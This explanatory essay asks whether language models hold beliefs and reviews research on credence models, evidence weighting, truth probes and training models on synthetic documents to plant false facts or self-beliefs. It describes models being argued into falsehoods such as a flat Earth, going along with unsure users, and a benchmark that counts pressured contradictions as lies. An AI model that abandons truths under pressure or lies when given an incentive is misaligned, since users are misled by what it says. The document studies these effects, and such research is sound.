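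The order of the options also still matters, at least for small models. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports large order effects in all three models tested. Researchers disagree about whether models respond to an option's letter or its position. According to *GYROval* (2026), telling a model that the options are in random order does not remove the bias, and researchers who can see only a model's text have to shuffle the options and ask again.

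Giving a steady answer is not enough for belief. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries when asked to pick a word. We can predict that answer fairly well, but it does not express a belief about anything.

### Arguing with a model about the Earth

Another way to test whether a model believes something is to argue with it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose five facts that seem hard to give up: that 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, astronauts landed on the moon and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They denied these facts to each model and kept going when it objected, sometimes appealing to friendship and trust and sometimes arguing that the model could not check its sources and so had no real knowledge.

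Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in if it accepted the falsehood or openly suspended judgement. All eight models available in October 2025 gave in, typically after three to eight turns. The eight successors they tested in February 2026 often held out longer, and some rejected the emotional appeals that had worked before. But the researchers eventually got each one to give in too, usually by getting it to concede that its confidence only reflected its training.

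Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the models did not hold these facts as core beliefs, which people tend to protect even when they cannot answer an objection. The study shows that a determined questioner can get a model to abandon an obvious truth, but it is weaker evidence of how firmly the model held that truth. The researchers ran each dialogue five times and counted the model as giving in at a given turn if it did so in any run. They did not put people through the same dialogues. A philosophy student who has just read Descartes may say she can't be sure she has hands and still act as though she has them.

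### One number behind sixteen answers

We would learn more by asking a model about the same thing in many ways and checking whether its answers fit together. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this on a large scale in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They quote a version of interpretationism from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), in which whether a system has beliefs depends on whether we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational.

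Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of cases, with 500 of each. In the first, the model read a short profile of a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and considered one of the players. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and considered which of two groups would have the higher average result.

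They gave nine models 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The model had to answer one with a number, another with a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the third with one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or whether to accept a bet that he was ill.

If the model has a credence that the patient is ill, that one number should help to explain all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call it z and treat it as a latent variable, which is a quantity that nobody observes but that researchers can infer from several responses. They assume that z is related to each kind of answer in a simple way. The probabilities that the model states follow a beta distribution with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ. This means that they average z, and that they cluster more tightly around it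 when φ is larger. For a decision, let P be the probability that the model says yes. Then

log[P/(1 − P)] = α + β log[z/(1 − z)].

The number β is always positive, so a higher credence makes a yes more likely. Both α and β can differ from one prompt to another. Suppose that for the screening decision β is 2 and α is log 16. The odds of a yes are then 16 times the square of the odds that the patient is ill. If z is 0.2, the odds of illness are 1 to 4, so the model is as likely to say yes as no. It says yes 80 per cent of the time if z is one third, and 16 per cent of the time if z is 0.1.

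Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and φ from some of the cases and then tried to predict a model's answers in cases they had held back. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions ordered correctly. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. For the most capable models, the concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weak models.

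The simplicity of these formulas matters because complicated enough formulas could encode any behaviour in a single number. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves, and two hidden numbers instead of one. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

### A threshold, a cost and a bet

Even so, z might measure something vaguer than a credence. A profile of an elderly patient with high blood pressure might make every worried-sounding answer more likely, even if the model has no view about kidney disease. Twelve of the decision prompts help with this problem because they specify when the model should say yes.

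Four of them give a threshold, such as screening the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. Another four offer a bet that wins r points if he is ill and loses one point if he is not. In the last four, failing to screen a sick patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone with credence z that the patient is ill expects to gain rz − (1 − z) points from the bet, so she should accept if z is greater than 1/(r + 1). Her expected loss is rz if she doesn't screen him and 1 − z if she does, so she should screen him above the same threshold. When r is 4, all three versions amount to acting if z is above 20 per cent.

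Smolin and Wilder compare the thresholds of three models in detail. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to acting at the right point in all three versions, which a general tendency to sound worried would not explain. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording, and models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to say yes in the other versions. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be caution about risk rather than confusion.

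They also predicted answers to a version they had not used to fit their formula, and answers about a new subject. For the most capable models, these predictions were still very accurate. The answers could have proved them wrong, just as Jack's could have proved his access table wrong.

Simply asking for a probability worked well with the best models. That single answer predicted their other answers over 90 per cent as well as all the remaining responses together did, measured by improvement over guessing. With weak models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers much less well.

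However, all 13 decisions were themselves answers to questions. Nobody screened a patient, and the bets earned points that the model could not spend. The decisions resemble the letters that LaPiere got from hoteliers, who were also responding in words to an imaginary situation. The experiment shows that a capable model's answers agree with one another on these subjects, but not whether they would agree with what the model did in a longer task. Smolin and Wilder say that testing other kinds of task is important future work.

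### Two tosses or forty

Two people can also give the same answer when their beliefs differ in an important way, such as how much new evidence should change them. Suppose one friend has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. Both say that the chance of heads is 0.5. If they began with no idea how the coin might be biased, a standard formula gives the chance of heads as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. After one more head, the first friend should move to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

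Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call what a belief currently predicts its content, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. For an ideal reasoner, the weight is the amount of evidence behind the belief, so it is 2 for the first friend and 40 for the second. To measure it in a model, they provide evidence with various proportions of heads, π, add m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and fit the equation

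new estimate = c + aπ + Sκ.

Here, *a* measures how much the old evidence still affects the estimate, and *S* measures how much the new tosses affect it. The weight is *m* × *a*/*S*. An ideal reasoner who has seen 64 tosses and then sees *m* = 16 more has *a* = 64/82 and *S* = 16/82, which gives a weight of 64. If a model's answers gave *a* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.32, the weight would be 25, so the model would be treating 64 tosses as if they were only 25.

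Li and colleagues tested nine downloadable models, the largest about fifty times the size of the smallest. They presented the 64 tosses either as a record of every result in order or as a summary of the totals, such as 27 heads and 37 tails. They then asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, or how likely the next toss was to be heads. Both forms contain the same evidence about the coin, and both questions have the same answer apart from the scale, so the weight should always be 64. Across the nine models, it ranged from 20 to 53 for a record and from 9 to 151 for a summary. The results for four of the models show how little pattern there was. The figure before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

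| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct test, Li and colleagues took cases in which a record and a summary had led a model to nearly the same estimate, and added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of the six models they ran themselves, one estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. Sometimes the estimate from the record moved farther, and sometimes the one from the summary did.

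They suggest that these models keep no count of the evidence and work out an answer each time from the text in front of them. A model can easily get a proportion from "27 heads and 37 tails" while ignoring the number of tosses. The models did much better when they could write out their reasoning first. Three models then usually noted the old totals, added the new ones and calculated an answer, and their answers gave the 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses in either form. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted the heads in its reasoning, its answer nearly always followed the wrong count.

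The study's appendices report better results for three commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 tosses as worth between 58 and 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 treated them as worth 66, with hardly any difference between records and summaries. GPT-6 Sol gave a record a weight of 67 to 72 but a summary only 39 to 49. Users cannot switch off Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning, so it reasoned before nearly all its answers, which may have helped. The other two had reasoning switched off, although Gemini still used some on 5 per cent of the prompts. Li and colleagues don't try to explain the differences, because the companies do not publish how the models work. Their main finding is therefore about downloadable models that answer straight away.

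People don't weigh evidence perfectly either. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that people's confidence depends more on how strongly the evidence points one way than on how much of it there is. A model that gives 64 tosses the wrong weight could still have a belief about the coin.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Smolin and Wilder kept the evidence fixed and varied the question, while Li and colleagues varied the evidence. A villager might express the same confidence in a footbridge under all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts, but we wouldn't know whether one creaking plank would change his mind. So a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Smolin and Wilder also told the models to reason before answering, and reasoning largely fixed the problem Li and colleagues had found.

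Li and colleagues found that small models could give different answers about the same coin at the same moment. After Llama-3.1-8B read a record of 64 tosses, the probability it gave to H as the next letter in the sequence depended strongly on the number of heads in the record, but its estimate of the number of heads in the next 100 tosses hardly did. When the prompt reported the coin's chance of heads instead of listing tosses, the estimate followed that chance but the probability of H did not. No single credence explains these answers, which agrees with Smolin and Wilder's finding that no single credence explained weak models' answers very well. The model is more like the friend who recognises "dreamt" but can't think of a word ending in "mt", and an access table would describe it better than one number.

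Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that a capable model has a credence about a patient, in the interpretationist's sense. But a doctor who reads "30 per cent" should not assume she knows how far that figure will move when she adds a blood test result; she would have to add it and ask again.

### Whose belief would it be?

When the man at the footbridge says the bridge is safe, we know whose belief he is expressing. This is less obvious with a chatbot, because the same trained model can take part in thousands of conversations at once. A belief might belong to the trained model, to one conversation, or to a character the model plays in many conversations, such as a helpful assistant. Goldstein and Lederman discuss these options, as does the philosopher David Chalmers in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025).

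Smolin and Wilder compared the first two possibilities in an experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about a case, then asked it for a probability five times, starting from the same written reasoning each time. They did this with five separately written pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in every subject, which gave 750 answers per model and subject. If the credence belonged only to the trained model, its answers should not depend on which piece of reasoning preceded them. But the reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case. One piece might focus on a patient's age, for example, and another on his healthy weight.

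The teacher in Zaller and Feldman's survey, who wanted more government spending in May and less in June, also seems to have answered from whatever came to mind. Zaller and Feldman could not return the teacher to the start of the first interview to see what other thoughts might have come up, but researchers can return a model to the start of a conversation as often as they like.

Answers from one conversation also helped to predict answers from another about the same case, though usually less well than answers from the same conversation did. It therefore seems best to attribute the credence partly to the trained model and partly to the conversation. Nearly every conversation will give the same answer about a fact like the capital of Afghanistan, so it does little harm to say that the model believes it. But if a model has just written a page of reasoning about a werewolf, its verdict may belong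 only to that conversation.

The third possibility, a character, fits *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), in which the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues compare chatbots to actors. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions, and, when the player gives up, names an object that fits its answers. If we go back a step and ask it to reveal the object again, it may name a different one that also fits. When it said that it had thought of an object, it was only saying what a player would say at that point in the game, and had not settled on one.

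An actor can also say things he believes, so showing that a chatbot is playing a role does not show that none of its answers express beliefs. We could change the role and see which answers stay the same, or we could present contrary evidence. Li and colleagues tried something like the second test. Some of their prompts told a model to assume a certain chance of heads, and others told it that a source had reported that chance. None of the three commercial models revised the assumption after 16 new tosses, but they gave the report no more weight than about two tosses. The user had asked for the assumption, so keeping to it was like staying in character, whereas the models treated the report as a claim that could be wrong. A model might answer "75 per cent" in both cases, so we would have to add more tosses to tell the two cases apart.

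### What a sceptic can say

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The sceptic can attribute the results to the models' having learned from text written by people who do have beliefs. What a doctor writes about a patient's chances is usually consistent with what she writes about whether to test him, so a model that imitates doctors well will also give consistent answers. If so, z is evidence about the people whose writing the model imitates.

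The model learned from people which judgements go with which decisions, as medical students do. For an interpretationist, this explains how the model came to fit the pattern but does not show that it has no beliefs. A representationalist will want to know whether the right kind of inner state produces the answers, and Smolin and Wilder did not look for one. Block's enormous table of stored replies would also pass their test, although no real model could store a reply for every possible patient.

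The comparison with Mrs T is weaker evidence against models having beliefs than it may seem, because a capable model, unlike her, can say that McKinley died, what an assassination is and who became president next. But the model would not react with surprise if McKinley walked into the room, so Schwitzgebel could reasonably call it an in-between case of belief.

Other sceptics emphasise that models are inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder cite studies in which models' stated probabilities broke the rules of probability, or their choices did not match what they had said, and reply that people do the same. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks believers must be perfectly consistent, but it does not show that a particular model has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder claim less for weak models, saying that their choices vary with something like a degree of belief but that the models do not reliably turn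 it into a probability or apply the rule in the prompt to it.

### When is a false answer a lie?

The café owner who told the hiker that the bridge was safe was lying, because he believed it wasn't. If he had believed it was safe, he would only have been mistaken. Richard Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark (2025) to separate honesty from accuracy in models in the same way. As a working definition, they take a model to believe what it consistently says in reply to neutral questions. They then give the model a reason to say something else, and count an answer that contradicts the neutral ones as a lie.

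Smolin and Wilder point out that such a test assumes models have beliefs we can elicit, and they think their results help justify this assumption. The support is strongest for capable models, whose stated probabilities predicted their other answers well, and much weaker for a model like GPT-3.5, which changed its answer when the word "view" replaced "thoughts". If a model like that contradicts itself under pressure, it may not be lying, because it may have had no belief on the question.

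It can also be hard to make a question neutral. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* describes an experiment that gave 45 models choices such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. It compared a plain question with a sentence such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" The second form made one model agree 32 percentage points more often and another 32 points less often, with the rest in between. Newer models tended to resist a user who sounded confident, but nearly all models went along with one who sounded unsure. Few models are likely to have had a prior view about the cat's name, so these changes were probably not lies.

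A model may also contradict itself under pressure for other reasons. Sokol and colleagues asked one DeepSeek model to be vulnerable and accept that the Earth is flat, and it agreed. GPT-4o did the same after a similar appeal, then described ships receding across a vast plain and a sun circling like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues take this as a sign that the claim had influenced its other answers, as a person's belief would. But a novelist could write the same description without believing it. The researchers excluded answers that a model had openly labelled as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model might have been pretending without saying so.

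They could have learned more by asking a question that depends on the Earth's shape without mentioning it. Suppose that, later in the same conversation, the user asks for the quickest way to fly from Sydney to Santiago. If the model suggests a direct flight across the South Pacific, it was probably only going along with her claim that the Earth is flat. If it suggests flying north across the United States, as the usual flat-Earth map would require, it may be keeping up the pretence consistently, or the conversation may have changed what it treats as true. Even then, the same model will still tell another user in a new conversation that the Earth is round.

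## Can looking inside an agent, or retraining it, settle what it believes?

When a model's answers don't settle whether it is pretending, we might hope to find out by looking inside it. Dennett (1975) considered the same hope about people in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*.

Dennett's example is Sam, a respected art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know the paintings are poor and be helping his son out of loyalty, or love may have blinded him to their faults. If he is acting out of loyalty, he will deny it for the rest of his life, so he will say and do the same things either way. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, as Dennett read her, thought that a person's beliefs are whatever makes sense of his whole life story, and that brain research could add nothing. A representationalist can hope that it would, because if beliefs are inner states, a brain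 scientist could record the states that go with the beliefs Sam openly holds and use those records to decode any belief he hides.

### Sentences in the brain

In the simplest version of this idea, the brain contains a box of sentences, and a person believes whatever is in the box. On the website Big Think, Dennett called this idea attractive because "we think we understand how sentences work to store information." But he thought a scientist who found such sentences would still have a lot of work to do.

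She would first have to read the sentences, so they would need a grammar and marks that her instruments could detect. They would also have to be largely consistent and fit what the person says, does and has had the chance to learn. Otherwise, Dennett says, finding them would be like finding the Lord's Prayer written in freckles on a man's back. Finally, something in the brain would have to read the sentences and use them to control what the person does. Researchers had found a nerve code in locusts that carries accurate information about wing position, but the insect apparently makes no use of it. When they replaced the signal with a random one, the locust flew just as well.

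A person may store a sentence and be able to repeat it without believing it. A character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads in a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berditchev. The line stuck in Dennett's memory, and he would have used it to answer a thousand-dollar question, but he did not count it among his beliefs. Similarly, an official who found the Pledge of Allegiance stored in a man's brain would not learn from it whether the man was a patriot.

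Dennett also imagined a surgeon who tries to write a belief into a man's brain by inserting "I have an older brother living in Cleveland." When a friend asks the man, Tom, whether he has any siblings, he says he has an older brother in Cleveland. The friend then asks for the brother's name. Tom may realise that he has no brother and take it back, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett thinks the surgeon has failed to give him a belief in either case. She would have to add many other beliefs that fit with it, such as the brother's name and where he went to school. Joan Straumanis suggested to Dennett that Tom might unconsciously invent these details himself to fit the inserted sentence.

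Suppose the scientist reads Sam's last thought, and it is "My consolation is that I fathered a great artist." Sam may still have been deceiving himself. Dennett concluded that we should ask why we were so sure that Sam had one belief and not the other.

Dennett's argument shows that the scientist needs behaviour to learn the code, but not that she needs it to check every sentence she reads afterwards. We can test a thermometer in ice and in boiling water and then trust it at temperatures in between. If her code had worked for thousands of Sam's ordinary beliefs, including his opinions of other painters, a clear reading of his opinion of his son would be good evidence. But his brain might handle a painful belief about his son differently from the beliefs she had used to learn the code, and nothing he did would reveal her mistake.

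### How a probe works

Researchers who study language models can record every number a model computes, which gives them a big advantage over brain scientists. The model turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers, then changes these lists in a series of steps called layers. The numbers at each layer are called activations. A probe is a small separate program that receives some of these activations, but not the sentence, and estimates whether the sentence is true.

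To build one, a researcher collects sentences that she knows to be true or false and records the model's activations for each. A simple probe multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability. If there were only two numbers, x and y, the formula would be

p = 1/(1 + e^−(ax + by + c)).

Suppose a is 2, b is −1 and c is 0. If "Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan" produces the activations 2 and 1, the total is 3 and the probability is 0.95. If "Herat is the capital of Afghanistan" produces −1 and 1, the total is −3 and the probability is 0.05. The researcher adjusts a, b and c until the probe separates her true sentences from her false ones, then tests it on new sentences.

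In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did this with high accuracy. They used sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none like "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recall in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

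A probe could have done well on the original sentences by detecting that "Paris" and "the capital of France" often occur together. It would then give the wrong answer if somebody added "not". Researchers can easily add negated sentences, but other confusions are harder to remove. They can train and test a probe only on sentences they already know to be true or false. Most of the true ones are also widely believed and easy to confirm online, so a probe that detected either property would look like one that detected truth. The difference would appear only on disputed questions, where people most want to use a probe.

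### Probing without an answer key

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe without telling it which answers were correct. They relied on "yes" and "no" not both being the right answer to a clear question. They gave a model the question "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations each time. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from each "No" version, because otherwise the probe might just detect the last word.

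The probe gives a probability p₊ that the "Yes" version is true and p₋ that the "No" version is. Burns and colleagues adjusted it to make the following penalty as small as possible on average:

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first part of the penalty is for inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1, and the second is for indecision, since one of them should be close to 0. The total penalty is 0.01 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 if both are 0.5, and 1.45 if both are 0.9.

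This method has the same weakness as inferring what a person wants from their actions alone. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the penalty unchanged, so a probe that gets every answer wrong does as well as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues scored the method by whichever labelling was more accurate, although they suggest that sentences joined by "and" could in principle be used to determine which one is correct.

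They tried the method on tasks that ranged from judging film reviews to common-sense questions. Averaged across five models, their probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time and the models' own answers 67.2 per cent. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. They then put some wrongly answered questions before each new one to encourage the models to answer wrongly too. One model's accuracy dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but their probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. It was as if they had found the café owner's real opinion of the bridge while he was telling customers that it was safe. However, most of the other models were not misled, so this result depends largely on one model.

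Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method, too, gave unreliable results when they rephrased sentences with negations. They argue that many properties besides truth would satisfy the formula. If most Westerners believe that cats are mammals, then they do not believe that cats are not mammals, so a probe that detected what most Westerners believe would be consistent and confident. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that the same problem arises because, once researchers have removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the method picks out the next most prominent difference between the two versions, which may have nothing to do with knowledge.

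### Four standards for a belief

These failures led Herrmann and Levinstein to propose four standards that an inner state should meet to count as a belief. In their view, a state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the beliefs we read from a model's internal state should be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers. This resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, given what the model had read. They rejected this because it is harder to test, and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than reasonable mistakes do.

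Coherence means that the probe's readings should fit together. If they show strong belief that Paris is in France, they should also show strong disbelief that Paris is not in France. The readings for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should be the same. The reading for a combination, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", should fit the readings for its parts. A researcher can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should add up to 1.

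Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs should work for every subject, so a probe that works for numbers but not for cities would fail. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities was different when the statements contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity, but accept that better tools might find a more complicated rule that works everywhere.

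The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its answers. The locust's wing code fails this test, however accurate it is. Researchers can test for use by changing a model's activations and seeing how its answers change. Suppose someone going out in the rain wants to stay dry and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If a researcher pushes its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, she has evidence that it was using that state. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler version of this test, altering activations to see if a model would change its judgment of whether a statement was true. But it is often hard to predict how a belief should affect a model's answers. A model whose goal is to deceive someone also does better if its beliefs are true,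 but it will use them to give very different answers from an honest model's.

Use is the most important of the four for a representationalist, because a state that does nothing cannot make a person or a model act. Uniformity is more a matter of convenience. A model could track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a model would still have beliefs in some sense, although no single inner state would represent them.

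An interpretationist may think none of this is necessary. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief do not require inner representations, but doubt that researchers could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, partly because a model cannot spend money it wins in a bet. Smolin and Wilder's results give some reason for more optimism, since one number predicted a capable model's answers to 16 different prompts. If a probe disagreed with all 16 answers, it would be hard to know whether to trust the probe or the answers without some cases where we already knew what the model believed.

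### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can try to create such cases by training a model to believe something false. They usually have another model write thousands of documents that take the falsehood for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and scripts. Then they train the first model to predict the words of these documents, just as it learned from ordinary text. Tom's surgeon gave him a single sentence about a brother in Cleveland, with nothing to support it, while thousands of documents can supply the brother's name, job and old school.

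*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares this with a method that doesn't require training a new model for each fact. The researchers trained 25 models on 10,000 documents each, with a different fact for every model. They also trained one model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as true. The second method worked better than stating a falsehood in an ordinary model's prompt. But when a user pushed back over several turns, the model held on to the falsehood less firmly than the models trained on documents.

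This is some evidence that training can plant a falsehood more deeply than an instruction can. But Sokol and colleagues argued models out of even "2 + 2 = 4", so giving in does not prove that a model was only pretending to believe the claim. A fairer test would be to put a planted falsehood and an ordinary truth under the same pressure and see which the model gives up first.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examines how deeply models believe facts implanted by training. Before training, a Llama model rated the training documents on most subjects as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents that began with a warning that they were synthetic. Training on them still changed its beliefs. This is odd, because a person who could see that a newspaper was forged would not normally believe the story in it.

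This may be because training adjusts the model to make the next word more likely, without requiring it to assess the document. The model can identify a document as artificial when asked, but it need not use this information during training, much as Jack could use what he knew about his neighbour for some tasks and not others. So it is misleading to think of this training as persuasion.

After training, the models rated documents about their own planted fact as more realistic than the original model had. Believing the fact could explain this, since an article seems more plausible to someone who thinks its claims are true. But the models had also been trained on thousands of very similar documents, so the style may have seemed more normal. A fairer test would use documents that deny the planted fact in the same style. If the models rated those as more realistic too, familiarity would be the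 better explanation.

### Late buses and missing answers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried to plant an attitude without stating it. They used the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that people's core beliefs about themselves affect what they think, notice and try to do. They chose six such beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposites, that one is worthy, lovable or capable.

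Another model wrote brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of each belief. Wu and colleagues then trained ten downloadable models on about 343 reactions at a time, all written from the same belief. The reactions hardly ever named the belief. The researchers tested the models with a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six replies to choose from, one for every belief. Many of the questions asked for things the training had not covered, such as how to cope with a problem or why something had happened. Nine clinicians who did not know the intended answers matched 79.5 per cent of the replies to the right belief.

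On these new kinds of question, the share of replies that expressed the trained belief rose from 16.7 per cent to between 31 and 41 per cent, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues calculated which of the six replies each model gave the highest probability, allowing for length, rather than having the models write their own.

The training did more than make the models gloomier or more cheerful. If it had changed only their tone, a model trained on "incapable" would have moved just as far towards "worthless" and "unlovable", and the trained belief would have accounted for 33 per cent of the choices with the same positive or negative tone. It accounted for 46 to 52 per cent. Tone still mattered a lot. When the researchers predicted how the choices of a model they had left out would change, tone alone explained 30 per cent of the variation, and adding the particular belief raised this to 40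 per cent. Models trained on "unlovable" moved further towards "worthless" (13.7 points) than towards "unlovable" (9.5 points).

Wu and colleagues then looked for effects on other tasks. Models trained on "incapable" said "I don't know" to factual questions more often than models trained on "capable", by 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points across five sets of trained models. When the researchers removed that option, the two versions got about the same number of questions right, so the "incapable" version did not know less. On questions that both could answer correctly, it said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. Models trained on "worthless" were also less likely than models trained on "worthy" to state a need of their own.

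Most of the other effects depended on whether the trained belief was negative or positive, and little on which belief it was. These included changes in how confident the models were, how much they trusted others and how readily they gave up on hard problems. The models' willingness to conform did not change. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In one model, Gemma-4-E4B, even the rate of "I don't know" answers depended partly on the belief being negative. It rose by 11.9 points for "incapable", but also by 7.4 and 6.2 points for the other two negative beliefs.

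The researchers also looked inside three of the models. They worked out how training had changed the activations on 12 questions of the kind used in training, then added the same change to an untrained model. At best, this reproduced 30 to 60 per cent of training's effect on the new kinds of question. This is better evidence that the models use these activations than an accurate probe would be, because changing the activations changed the answers.

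### Is it a belief about oneself?

The "I don't know" result is hard to explain as mere copying, because the training reactions contained no factual questions. But there are two reasons to doubt that the models came to believe they themselves were incapable.

The models' judgements about other people also changed. Wu and colleagues asked the questionnaire about Sam, whose thoughts they had used to train some of the models, and about Jordan, who had never appeared in training. Judgements about Jordan changed nearly as much as the models' judgements about themselves. People who think they are incapable do not usually think the same of strangers. The models may have learned something closer to "people are incapable", or a general way of describing anyone.

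The other is that the models' replies depended little on the situation. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers measured how likely each reply was after a neutral opening and subtracted this from the reply's score in the real situation. The shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Training had mostly made the model more likely to give one sort of reply, whatever had happened. By contrast, a person who thinks she is incapable should react differently to failing an exam than to a friend forgetting her birthday.

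Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that behaves as Beck's theory predicts. They did not test how their models responded to contrary evidence, although Li and colleagues found that such a test could distinguish models that had given the same answers. We would learn a good deal by showing the "incapable" model that it had just answered 20 questions correctly and seeing whether it stopped saying "I don't know".

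### What planted beliefs can calibrate

Experimenters have planted beliefs in people, for example by secretly altering answers about a film of a kidnapping. With a model, they can also repeat the training from the same starting point and keep an untrained copy for comparison. So a researcher could test a probe or a questionnaire by training some models on a falsehood and others on neutral text, then asking a colleague to use it to tell them apart. She would learn how often the method detects a planted falsehood and how often it indicates one she did not plant.

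She would still have to check what the training had done, because she knows only what she put into it. Wu and colleagues also trained some models on emotionally neutral reactions, which unintentionally made them choose "worthy" replies 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points more often than before. If she had used these models as examples of models with no planted belief, she would have marked a questionnaire wrong for detecting the change.

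Planted beliefs are also unusually simple. When Wu and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 515 adults, people who picked an "incapable" reply to one kind of question were hardly more likely to pick "incapable" than "worthless" or "unlovable" for another. The models, by contrast, had learned from reactions written from a single belief, and replacing some of these with reactions from another belief weakened the effect. A method that works on such simple beliefs may fail on those a model has picked up from years of newspapers, textbooks and arguments that contradict one another.

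Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model believes a new drug is safe. A researcher could train one copy of the model on documents that assume the drug is safe and another on documents that assume it is dangerous, build a probe that tells the two copies apart, and then try the probe on the original model. If the original's activations closely resembled those of the first copy, this would be some evidence that it believed the drug was safe. If they fell halfway between those of the two copies, the original might be unsure, have no view, or hold an ordinary belief in a form that neither copy shared. To find out which, the researcher would have to ask the original whether it would give the drug to a particular patient.
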